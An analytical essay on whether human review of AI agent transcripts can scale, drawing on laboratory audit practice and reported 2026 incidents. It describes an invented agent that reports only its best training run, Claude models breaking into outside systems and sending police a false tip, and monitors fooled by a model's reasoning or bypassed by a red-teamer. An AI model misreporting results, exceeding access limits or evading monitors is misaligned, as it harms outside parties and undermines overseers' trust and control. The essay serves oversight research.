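In the invented example below, a researcher asks an AI agent whether a new training setting makes a model more accurate. With the old setting, the model's accuracy was 72.5 per cent. The seed is a number that fixes the random parts of a training run.

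| Step | Kind of record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Command | Train with the new setting, seed 1 |
| 42 | Tool result | Accuracy 71.8% |
| 43 | Reasoning | Seed 1 looks unrepresentative, so try others |
| 44 | Command | Train with seeds 2 and 3 |
| 45 | Tool result | Accuracy 72.3% and 73.9% |
| 46 | File change | Results file lists seed 3 only |
| 47 | Report | The new setting raises accuracy from 72.5% to 73.9% |

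The three runs average 72.7 per cent, hardly better than the old setting. The agent has tested into compliance, but a colleague who reads only the report or the results file cannot tell, because only the transcript shows all three runs.

Few companies publish how many transcripts they hold. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic describes searching roughly 481 million for signs that models had reached the internet during tests. Only some of these transcripts record research, because the collection also included training environments and the logs of subagents (agents started by another agent). At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 80 million hours, or a year's work for 42,000 people. Ten minutes would be far too short for some, since the test runs that worried Anthropic most each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

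### How a transcript differs from an audit trail

| | Laboratory audit trail | Agent transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Software, except for the typed reason | Software records commands and results; the model writes the reasoning |
| Stated reason | Short, chosen by the analyst | Often long, generated by the model |
| Attribution | A named user, unless staff share passwords | A run or account, which a person or another agent may have started |
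| Rerunning the work | Software can recalculate from the stored signal | Code can run again, but the agent may act differently |
| Speed | Limited by analysts and instruments | Limited mainly by computing power |

The commands and tool results are most like an audit trail, provided the agent cannot edit them. The results file and report are more like an analyst's notebook, because the agent decides what goes in them. In the example, a reviewer who compared the results file with steps 42 and 45 would find the missing runs.

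A model's written reasoning may not explain its actions, even when it runs to pages and seems far more informative than "Baseline set wrongly". Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had configured the tests wrongly and left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

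Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It then tested the explanation by editing the evidence in the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and restarting the model from points in it. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown single tool results without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

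Investigators can give a model the same task again with one fact changed and no memory of the first attempt. A laboratory cannot do this with an analyst who has interpreted a chromatogram, so in this respect a model's stated reason is easier to test than a person's. The test can also support the stated reason. Claude Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company but part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But such experiments take skilled staff, and Anthropic had examined only three of the four incidents in depth by the time of its report.

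Reruns also show that one transcript is weak evidence of an agent's usual behaviour. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, and anyone reading that transcript would have been reassured. But when investigators restarted the model, it continued the attack in most reruns.

Attribution is harder because one person can start many agents, and agents can start others. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, on a stage of AI use that the company is moving towards. At that stage, Claude starts most of the agents, hundreds to thousands of them run, and people "monitor by exception". A transcript may then name the account behind an action that no person knew about. AI may also have done work that is recorded under a person's name. The researchers found traces of AI in 17 per cent of pull requests in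 a large sample of open-source projects, but this is a minimum, because programmers can use AI on their own computers and submit the code under their own names.

### How people review AI-written code

The best evidence on human checking concerns code, because companies keep a dated record of who reviewed each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

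Output per developer had roughly doubled by the end. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
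| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer continued to write about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Like a signed statement of "no issues found" in a laboratory, an approval without comments doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the change, or whether they read it at all.

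Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage. A team reverts a change only after someone notices a fault, so a low revert rate, like a low correction rate in clinical trials, can mean either good work or poor checking.

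When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review. The people who reviewed AI-written code therefore do not seem to have approved it without checking. The company's difficulty was that no human reviewed a growing share of changes, and late in the study it began letting software approve some of them automatically.

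Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in human review when they compared early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to June 2026 in 2,135 open-source repositories, mostly from AI developers. People other than the author still reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no detected AI use. For accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, typically with automation, the rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30 per cent. In repositories active throughout, the rate for these accounts fell to about 40 per cent.

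In the code that people did review, comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of their early-2024 rate for changes without detected AI use and 36 per cent for those with it. The researchers took this as a sign that reviewers were paying less attention. But regular contributors were also submitting more code, with a median increase of 183 per cent. Multiplying 2.83 by 0.46 gives 1.3, so reviewers may have been writing as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. The calculation is rough because one figure is a median for contributors and the other is an average over all changes.

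Reviewers increasingly use AI to help them read code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25 per cent used it to decide which changes within a pull request deserved attention. Most said they check whether AI comments are valid, though a survey cannot show how well they do so. Some researchers at AI companies say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

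Neither the company study nor the open-source study planted known faults, so neither can measure what share of errors reviewers catch. A randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, comes closer to measuring the skills reviewers need. Developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and debugging than those who learned without it, and were not significantly faster on average. If the same happens to reviewers, they may become less able to recognise faults just as they have more code to check.

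### Testing the people instead of the record

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking the approvers' understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it at short notice. Those people must explain its design, code and results without using AI to produce their answers. If they can't, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they can.

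Auditors would check a sample of contributions, as a quality unit does. If the people responsible would fail an audit on a quarter of all contributions, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5 per cent, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. The method is better at detecting a general loss of understanding than a single bad experiment, as its designers acknowledge. No company has tried it yet. It would catch a researcher who approved the example report without knowing how many runs there were, but it could pass one who understood the work perfectly and chose to report only the best run.

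### What Anthropic found in its own transcripts

The 2026 incidents at Anthropic show how long a recorded action can wait for a reader.

| Recorded action | When it happened | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into outside systems in three incidents | Earliest in April 2026 | From 23 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 does the same | January 2026 | August |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September |

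Anthropic began reviewing its security tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which staff thought a model could have reached the internet, and found the first three incidents. The collection was missing a set of transcripts that belonged in it, so reading it more carefully would not have found them. Laboratory reviewers face the same problem when a run is saved in another folder. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the January incident was among them.

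The false police tip came to light separately. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. It submitted the form without a name or contact details.

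Anthropic found the submission 72 days later and told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had a copy all along, but Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they looked for it only after Anthropic contacted them. The copy was in the site's tip records, marked as spam, and had never reached an investigator. Neither outlet reports whether a person or a program first noticed the tip in Anthropic's records.

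A reviewer who checked only whether the model had followed its instructions might have passed the run, because the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. A laboratory reviewer who checked only whether staff at Ava had followed the written procedure could have made the same mistake, because that procedure required trial injections.

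Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) also describes models that ran commands on other organisations' servers, accessed paywalled data and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests. That result is encouraging but limited, because the developers already knew which cases the tools had to block.

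### AI as the first reader

Since people cannot read millions of transcripts, AI companies have AI models read them first. In its largest search, Anthropic first scanned the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent. Claude then read those, which would have taken about 800 people a year at ten minutes per transcript. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

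That search was an exception report on a huge scale, and it could find only what its first scan described. Anthropic announced the result 19 days before it found the police tip. The two searches had different aims, and the tip may have been outside the collection or below the severity threshold. A clean result for break-ins gave no assurance about false statements on web forms.

Other AI systems check records during or soon after a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Offline monitors read transcripts afterwards. Audit trails can likewise be reviewed before or after a batch is released, but the timing matters more with an AI agent because it can act on an outside system within seconds. For critical uses in medicines manufacturing,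 the draft Annex 22 would probably bar large language models from both kinds of monitoring.

To measure an AI reader's accuracy, a company needs transcripts in which it already knows what happened. Anthropic replayed its first three incidents to several monitors:

| AI reader | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught such behaviour reliably |
| Security classifiers released with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
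| Classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

The offline monitors missed the most serious incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. The same problem can arise when a second nurse hears the first nurse's calculation before checking the dose. One remedy would be to show one reader only the commands and results, show another the full transcript, and have a person review any cases where the two disagree.

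Three incidents are also too few to estimate the miss rate well. By the calculation used earlier for planted changes, a monitor that misses 63 per cent of such incidents has a 5 per cent chance of catching all three. A company would need hundreds of varied cases to show a low miss rate, and a large set of ordinary transcripts to measure false alarms. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had 9,200 to read.

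Serious faults seem to be rare in ordinary use, though the evidence comes from the monitors themselves. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), reports that offline monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. Anyone reading responses at random would see long runs of harmless text, and people miss the most faults under those conditions. On hard tasks, however, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish, or to appear to have finished, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Reviewers with little time would do better to start with transcripts of hard tasks, and AI readers have already proved useful there. METR reports that in 2025 an AI review of the reasoning of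 OpenAI's GPT-5 found many cases of cheating.

### METR's judgement of the monitoring

In its first risk report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR concluded that the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. METR says one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and planning would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thought that current models, which write out their reasoning on hard tasks, would find it very hard to do the same.

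In October METR gave a more critical view of Anthropic's case for safety in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

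The review was fairly light, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors or search transcripts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during that process. METR was due to investigate the four break-ins separately, with wide access to transcripts and staff, under an agreement Anthropic had announced in September.

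### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes trust an AI system's result without reading any record of how the system reached it. The system writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. Wrong approaches or misleading reasons the system gave along the way don't affect whether the finished proof is valid, and anyone can run the check again.

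A person still has to read the statement being proved. Suppose an agent must prove that a program sorts lists correctly. If the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The statement must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. The reviewer should also check the proof for added assumptions, which Lean can list. This review requires an expert, who may have to read only ten lines instead of ten thousand.

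Most research does not end in a statement of this kind. In the training example, a program could rerun seed 3 and confirm that the accuracy was 73.9 per cent. The report would pass that check even though it omitted two runs, which are in the transcript at steps 42 and 45.

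## Does the laboratory experience carry over to AI-run research?

Since a rerun can confirm a report that leaves out two of its three runs, someone still has to look at the transcript. The laboratories' experience suggests that this should not be a person reading line by line. The argument has three premises:

1. Human review of audit trails has worked only under certain conditions. The reviewer had a narrow search, a recognisable fault, the right knowledge and access, and someone who acted on the finding in time.
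2. AI-run research breaks some of these conditions, above all the small number of relevant entries.
3. The time people have for reading does not grow with the records.

If all three hold, routine reading of entries will become a formality. People will do more good by setting search rules, testing them and investigating the entries they flag.

The third premise is too strong as worded, because companies can hire more reviewers. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers grew by half while pull requests tripled. The argument requires only that reading time grow more slowly than the records.

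AI tools might help each reader check more in an hour, but so far they have also made work for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after code projects adopted an AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 14 per cent more comments per pull request and 10 per cent more pull requests. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up. However, a survey cannot establish the cause, and developers may have turned to AI review because they had so much to review.

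The second premise is only partly true. In some ways an agent transcript is easier to check than an audit trail, because investigators can search the text and restart the agent from any step. The difficulties are the volume of text and the speed at which an agent can do harm.

### People approving an agent's commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the closest thing to a planted-fault test of people checking an agent's actions. Claude Code, a programming tool, used to ask users to approve each command their settings did not already allow, and they approved 97 per cent. For the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command.

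Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, however long the session was.

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for making the automated check the default. The testers were working on someone else's project and had little at stake, so the study may exaggerate how careless a professional reviewer would be. Some of the decline could be a selection effect, because people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner. But most testers approved the fault even though it was the easiest kind to catch, visible in a single entry.

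Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Many of these rejections may be matters of preference, so the figure does not measure how often users detect problems, but it does suggest that they read plans, which involve larger decisions, more carefully than they read commands.

### The filter example, a hundred times larger

The earlier filter example had 100,000 entries, of which 10 were improper. The rule caught 80 per cent of improper entries, had a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and left a reviewer 34 hours of reading. Suppose that an AI research group produces 10 million entries a month, with 1,000 improper ones, and uses the same rule. It flags:

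0.80 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 9,999,000 ≈ 800 + 99,990 ≈ 100,800 entries

Reading the records at two minutes each takes 3,360 hours, or 21 people working full-time. The laboratory would have needed about as many people to read its whole audit trail without a filter.

If the research group still has only 34 hours, its reviewer can read about 1 per cent of the flagged entries. About eight of these will be improper, and a reviewer who recognises 70 per cent of them will find five or six. That is the same number as in the laboratory, but out of 1,000 improper entries rather than 10.

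The group can review the flagged entries in 34 hours and still catch 800 faults only if there are no more than about 208 false alarms. The false alarm rate must therefore fall from 1 per cent to 208/9,999,000, or about 0.002 per cent. Making the rule stricter is not enough, because a stricter rule also misses more faults. The table uses the signal detection model from earlier to estimate how many.

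| | Laboratory | Same rule | Same rule, made stricter | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 100,000 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 1% | 0.007% | 0.002% |
| Improper entries flagged | 80% | 80% | 27% | 80% |
| Reading time | 34 hours | 3,360 hours | 34 hours | 34 hours |
| Flagged entries that are improper | 1 in 126 | 1 in 126 | about 1 in 4 | about 4 in 5 |

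With the better rule, most of the remaining items are true faults, so the reviewer no longer has to search for something rare. The reviewer instead has to investigate each fault, and two minutes is far too short for that. At one hour each, the 800 true faults would take 800 hours.

A rule that catches 80 per cent of faults and never raises a false alarm would still flag 1,008 faults in 12.6 million entries, enough to fill the 34 hours. Beyond that volume, people could not read about each fault separately and would have to group faults by cause and fix the causes.

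All this assumes that faults increase in proportion to the records. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, doubted this for computer security, because faster machines would write more audit records without attracting proportionately more attacks. If only 10 of the 10 million entries were improper, a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent would keep the time spent reading flagged entries to 34 hours. But only about 1 in 126 flagged entries would be improper, so the reviewer would again be looking for something rare.

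Axelsson's example was a small computer installation that writes a million audit records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. A detector that caught 70 per cent of the intrusive records would need a false alarm rate of 0.001 per cent for 58 per cent of its alarms to be true. Studies of power stations and other industrial plants led him to think operators would stop taking alarms seriously if half were false, but nobody had yet tested this in computer security.

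AI monitors can be this selective. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its coding agents' transcripts over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, which is at most about one in 10,000 and possibly much less. Many of these conversations came from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation set off the highest alert.

However, a monitor can also have a low alert rate because it misses things. OpenAI says its monitor caught every case that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so the monitor's miss rate for everything else is unknown. The hundredfold example therefore does not rule out human review of flagged entries, but how well that review works depends on the monitor's miss rate, which someone has to measure.

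### Letting AI read everything

Because AI can read every transcript, people arguably need not read entries or write search rules. Anthropic's automated check was not subject to fatigue, and it blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved. A company that distrusts one AI reader can add others from different developers.

This is a good reason to stop relying on people as routine readers, which supports much of the argument, but people still need to test the AI readers. In Anthropic's study, the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands (5 per cent) that the automated check let through, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. Having people approve the same commands would therefore have added little where the check was weakest.

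Outside testers at Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, did better. They attacked the automated check with planted commands, and Anthropic used the results to improve it. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks, which it had kept secret from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not have fitted the check to them. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and its miss rate over both sets fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

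*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of the same product, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate well above the 17 per cent Anthropic had reported, partly because the check did not monitor file edits. In the training example, a reader with the same gap would have missed the agent editing its results file to list only the best run.

Adding more AI readers helps less than it might seem, because they make similar mistakes. If two readers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

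m₁m₂ + ρ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

Two readers who each miss 10 per cent of errors would both miss 1 per cent of them if their misses were independent, but 3.25 per cent if their misses had a correlation of 0.25. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a correlation of about 0.25 when 15 openly available models judged simple true and false claims. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

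In the researchers' tests, pairing models from different developers lowered the correlation between the two models but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim. The share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one method of reading the models' internal states, and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. Each model's accuracy mattered about as much as the difference between the two.

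Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time. The test sentences were often ambiguous, and an "error" meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, so the figures may not apply to clear-cut faults.

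Newer models may be more accurate without being more independent of one another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. The problem is presumably worst when a model reads its own output. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, as saying staff have "really no choice" but to have another copy of the company's Astra model read the first one's output.

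Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial test that needs no answer key. The tester gives each AI reader two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "the report includes every run" and "the report omits at least one run". A reader that accepts both is wrong about one. If two readers both accept both statements, the tester can tell without opening the transcript that they have accepted the same false statement. But the test cannot expose two readers that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, so planted faults are still necessary to catch that error.

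AI readers also depend on what the company records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that stopped Anthropic's safety filters from blocking dangerous exchanges with contractors. The same setting turned off the logging of flagged exchanges, so nothing reached the reviewers. The raw transcripts still existed, but someone would have had to know to check them. This resembles a laboratory whose exception report is empty because its search no longer works.

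### Rerunning the work instead

Scientists usually trust a result because others can reproduce it, and few ask to see the original notebook. AI makes checking results easier, since agents can rerun code at any hour and a program can verify a formal proof. One might argue that if the result holds up, the transcript's contents hardly matter.

For experiments that take little compute, this objection is largely right. In the training example, the three accuracies have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If someone ran the new setting with ten fresh seeds, the average would have a standard error of about 0.35. It would probably come out near 72.7 per cent, and the reported 73.9 would look like luck without anyone having to open the transcript.

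But rerunning the work takes ten training runs, while a reviewer can find the omitted runs by reading two lines of the transcript. For a model that takes weeks to train, the record may be the only practical check. Rerunning the work also cannot undo harm the agent did along the way, such as breaking into another company's system.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how much records help, using two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. In one experiment, the researchers gave the systems five candidate results and reversed the test scores, so that the candidates that had done worst in training did best on the final test. The AI Scientist v2 then chose the worst candidate 49 per cent of the time, though it had never done so before the reversal. In other runs, the systems sometimes used only part of a data set or made up new data without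 disclosing this in their papers.

The researchers then had an AI reader look for four kinds of fault in sets where half the projects were faulty. It caught 32 per cent of selective reporting cases from the paper alone and 67 per cent when it also had the logs and code. Across all four kinds, the logs and code raised its accuracy from 51 per cent, no better than guessing, to 74 per cent.

Even with the full record, the reader, a 2025 model, wrongly flagged 30 per cent of sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 projects were faulty, it would flag about 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 sound ones. A current model would probably do better, but the comparison still shows that a paper can leave out information a checker needs.

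### Reviews that deter without detecting

A review may also prevent faults that it would seldom have caught. Suppose an analyst gains g by altering a result and loses L if someone finds out, and the chance of discovery is q. A calculating analyst will leave the result alone if:

q × L > g

In the earlier sampling example, a random sample of 299 entries had a 0.3 per cent chance of including the one altered entry among 100,000. If the reviewer was sure to recognise it, the sample would deter the analyst whenever the loss from being caught was more than about 330 times the gain from altering the entry. Losing a career could easily outweigh the few hours saved by not repeating a test. A review that nearly always finds nothing could therefore still be worthwhile.

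Audit trail review deters staff from falsifying results only if they fear being caught more than they fear reporting a failure. At Able Laboratories, staff feared for their jobs if batches failed, and had little reason to fear the audit trail because the quality unit did not read it.

Deterrence probably does not work in the same way on an AI agent, which has no career to lose and may keep no memory of a run after it ends. A developer can use discovered faults to train the next version, but the model might then learn to evade the rule used to find the faults instead of learning not to commit them. A random check that is not used in training would help show which the model had learned.

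Deterrence also depends on what the agent believes about its situation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning before it published its harmful package. The model wrote that publishing it on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. If it published the package because it believed this, a threat of review would have made little difference, since it would have expected a reviewer to find no real harm. Anthropic's later experiments cast doubt on that explanation, which makes the effect of a threat even harder to predict.

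Human review can still deter the people who supervise agents. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. This is a good reason to keep a small number of unpredictable human checks, but not to have people read everything, because deterrence depends on the chance and consequences of being caught rather than on how many pages a reviewer signs.

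### A record made up mostly of failures

The first premise relies heavily on inspection reports, which record what went wrong. In thousands of laboratories, colleagues may read audit trails carefully and correct faults before anyone outside hears of them. If so, the conditions in the first premise might describe only the reviews that became public, and ordinary reading might work better than it appears to.

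No one has counted the successful reviews, so the inspection record cannot show that most human review fails. It does show how review can fail. For example, the improper result may not be in the folder that the reviewer opens, which can happen in a good laboratory too.

Experiments with radiologists, trial monitors and paid testers also support the claim that people miss rare faults. The researchers did not select participants for having already failed, and in several of the studies they knew the right answers or had independent auditors. None of these studies examined audit trails, so an experiment in ordinary laboratories, with changes planted in routine work, could still show that the first premise is too pessimistic.

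For AI-run research, at least one review provides a useful base rate. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six of them, or about one in 23,500. A person who read 299 runs chosen at random would have had about a 1.3 per cent chance of opening one of the six. Anthropic's automated search had found them by the day after it began. These figures cover one kind of serious fault in one kind of test, so they are a poor guide to how often agents misreport research results.

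### Someone has to answer for the work

A Qualified Person certifies a batch of medicine without having watched every test, and patients and regulators can see from the signature who decided to release it. On this view, a named person should also answer for AI-run research, even if they could not have found a fault in its records, because otherwise a company could blame the model for everything.

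The objection is sound, but it is a reason to make someone responsible, not to have that person read entries. Bodkin and colleagues would hold whoever directed the work and accepted its results accountable for all of it, however much AI did. They also discuss what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control. Someone who signed for 10 million unread entries would be in that position.

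A person can reasonably sign for things they can know. For the training example, these would include why the experiment compared the two settings, how many runs were planned, which searches the company made of the transcript, and what share of planted faults those searches caught when last tested. If the signer cannot answer such questions, the company has a reason to hold back the result. Signing for these things is a narrower promise than "I have reviewed the records", but an auditor could check whether it was true.

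Bodkin and colleagues propose protecting individuals by holding the organisation responsible for a failed audit and not disciplining the staff involved. That may encourage honest answers, but it also weakens deterrence because staff have less at stake personally. A company might keep the protection for staff who show gaps in understanding and still punish those who knowingly sign a false statement.

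### What to expect if the argument is right

The argument leads to predictions that companies could test with their own records.

| Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| People approve nearly all routine entries, including most planted faults | At high volume, people catch most planted faults that they had no warning of |
| Reading time per entry falls as each reviewer's load grows | Reading time holds steady after the load doubles |
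| Serious faults come to light mainly through searches, comparisons of records or outsiders | Routine readers are the first to report most serious faults |
| A second AI reader removes fewer misses than it would if its errors were independent | The share of planted faults that both miss is close to the product of their separate miss rates |
| People catch more faults in a few plans than in many commands | Planted flaws in plans get through as often as dangerous commands |
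| An hour spent on search rules finds more faults than an hour spent reading | Reading finds as many in a controlled comparison |

An approval rate near 100 per cent proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if improper entries were rare. The same caution applies to *On Autopilot?* (2026), which found that most pull requests written by people with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review, since those changes may have been sound. Only planting faults can show whether a reviewer would reject bad work.

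Reading time is also easy to mismeasure. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes merged more slowly, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction, because they measured elapsed time. A change can wait three days and then be read for ten seconds. The number of review rounds did not rise, and the researchers attributed the delay to a bottleneck in reviewing. To test the prediction, a company would have to log how long each change was open on a reviewer's screen.

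The published incidents fit the prediction about how serious faults come to light. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. Two of the three organisations that Claude models had broken into had not noticed before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. But a fault that a routine reader caught early would be less likely to make the news. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others for companies to examine known defects, how much human and automated review each had received, and how long each took to discover. If companies also recorded who found each defect first, the prediction would be easy to check.

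No one has yet tested the prediction about how best to spend an hour of review. To test it, a company could plant the same varied faults in copies of 200 research projects and assign the projects at random to two teams with equal hours. One team would read transcripts, and the other would write search rules, test them on separate examples and investigate the records those rules flagged. Someone outside both teams would have to choose the faults, or the second team might write rules for faults it already knew about. Repeating the comparison with ten times as many records and the same hours would show whether the readers fall behind as volume grows.
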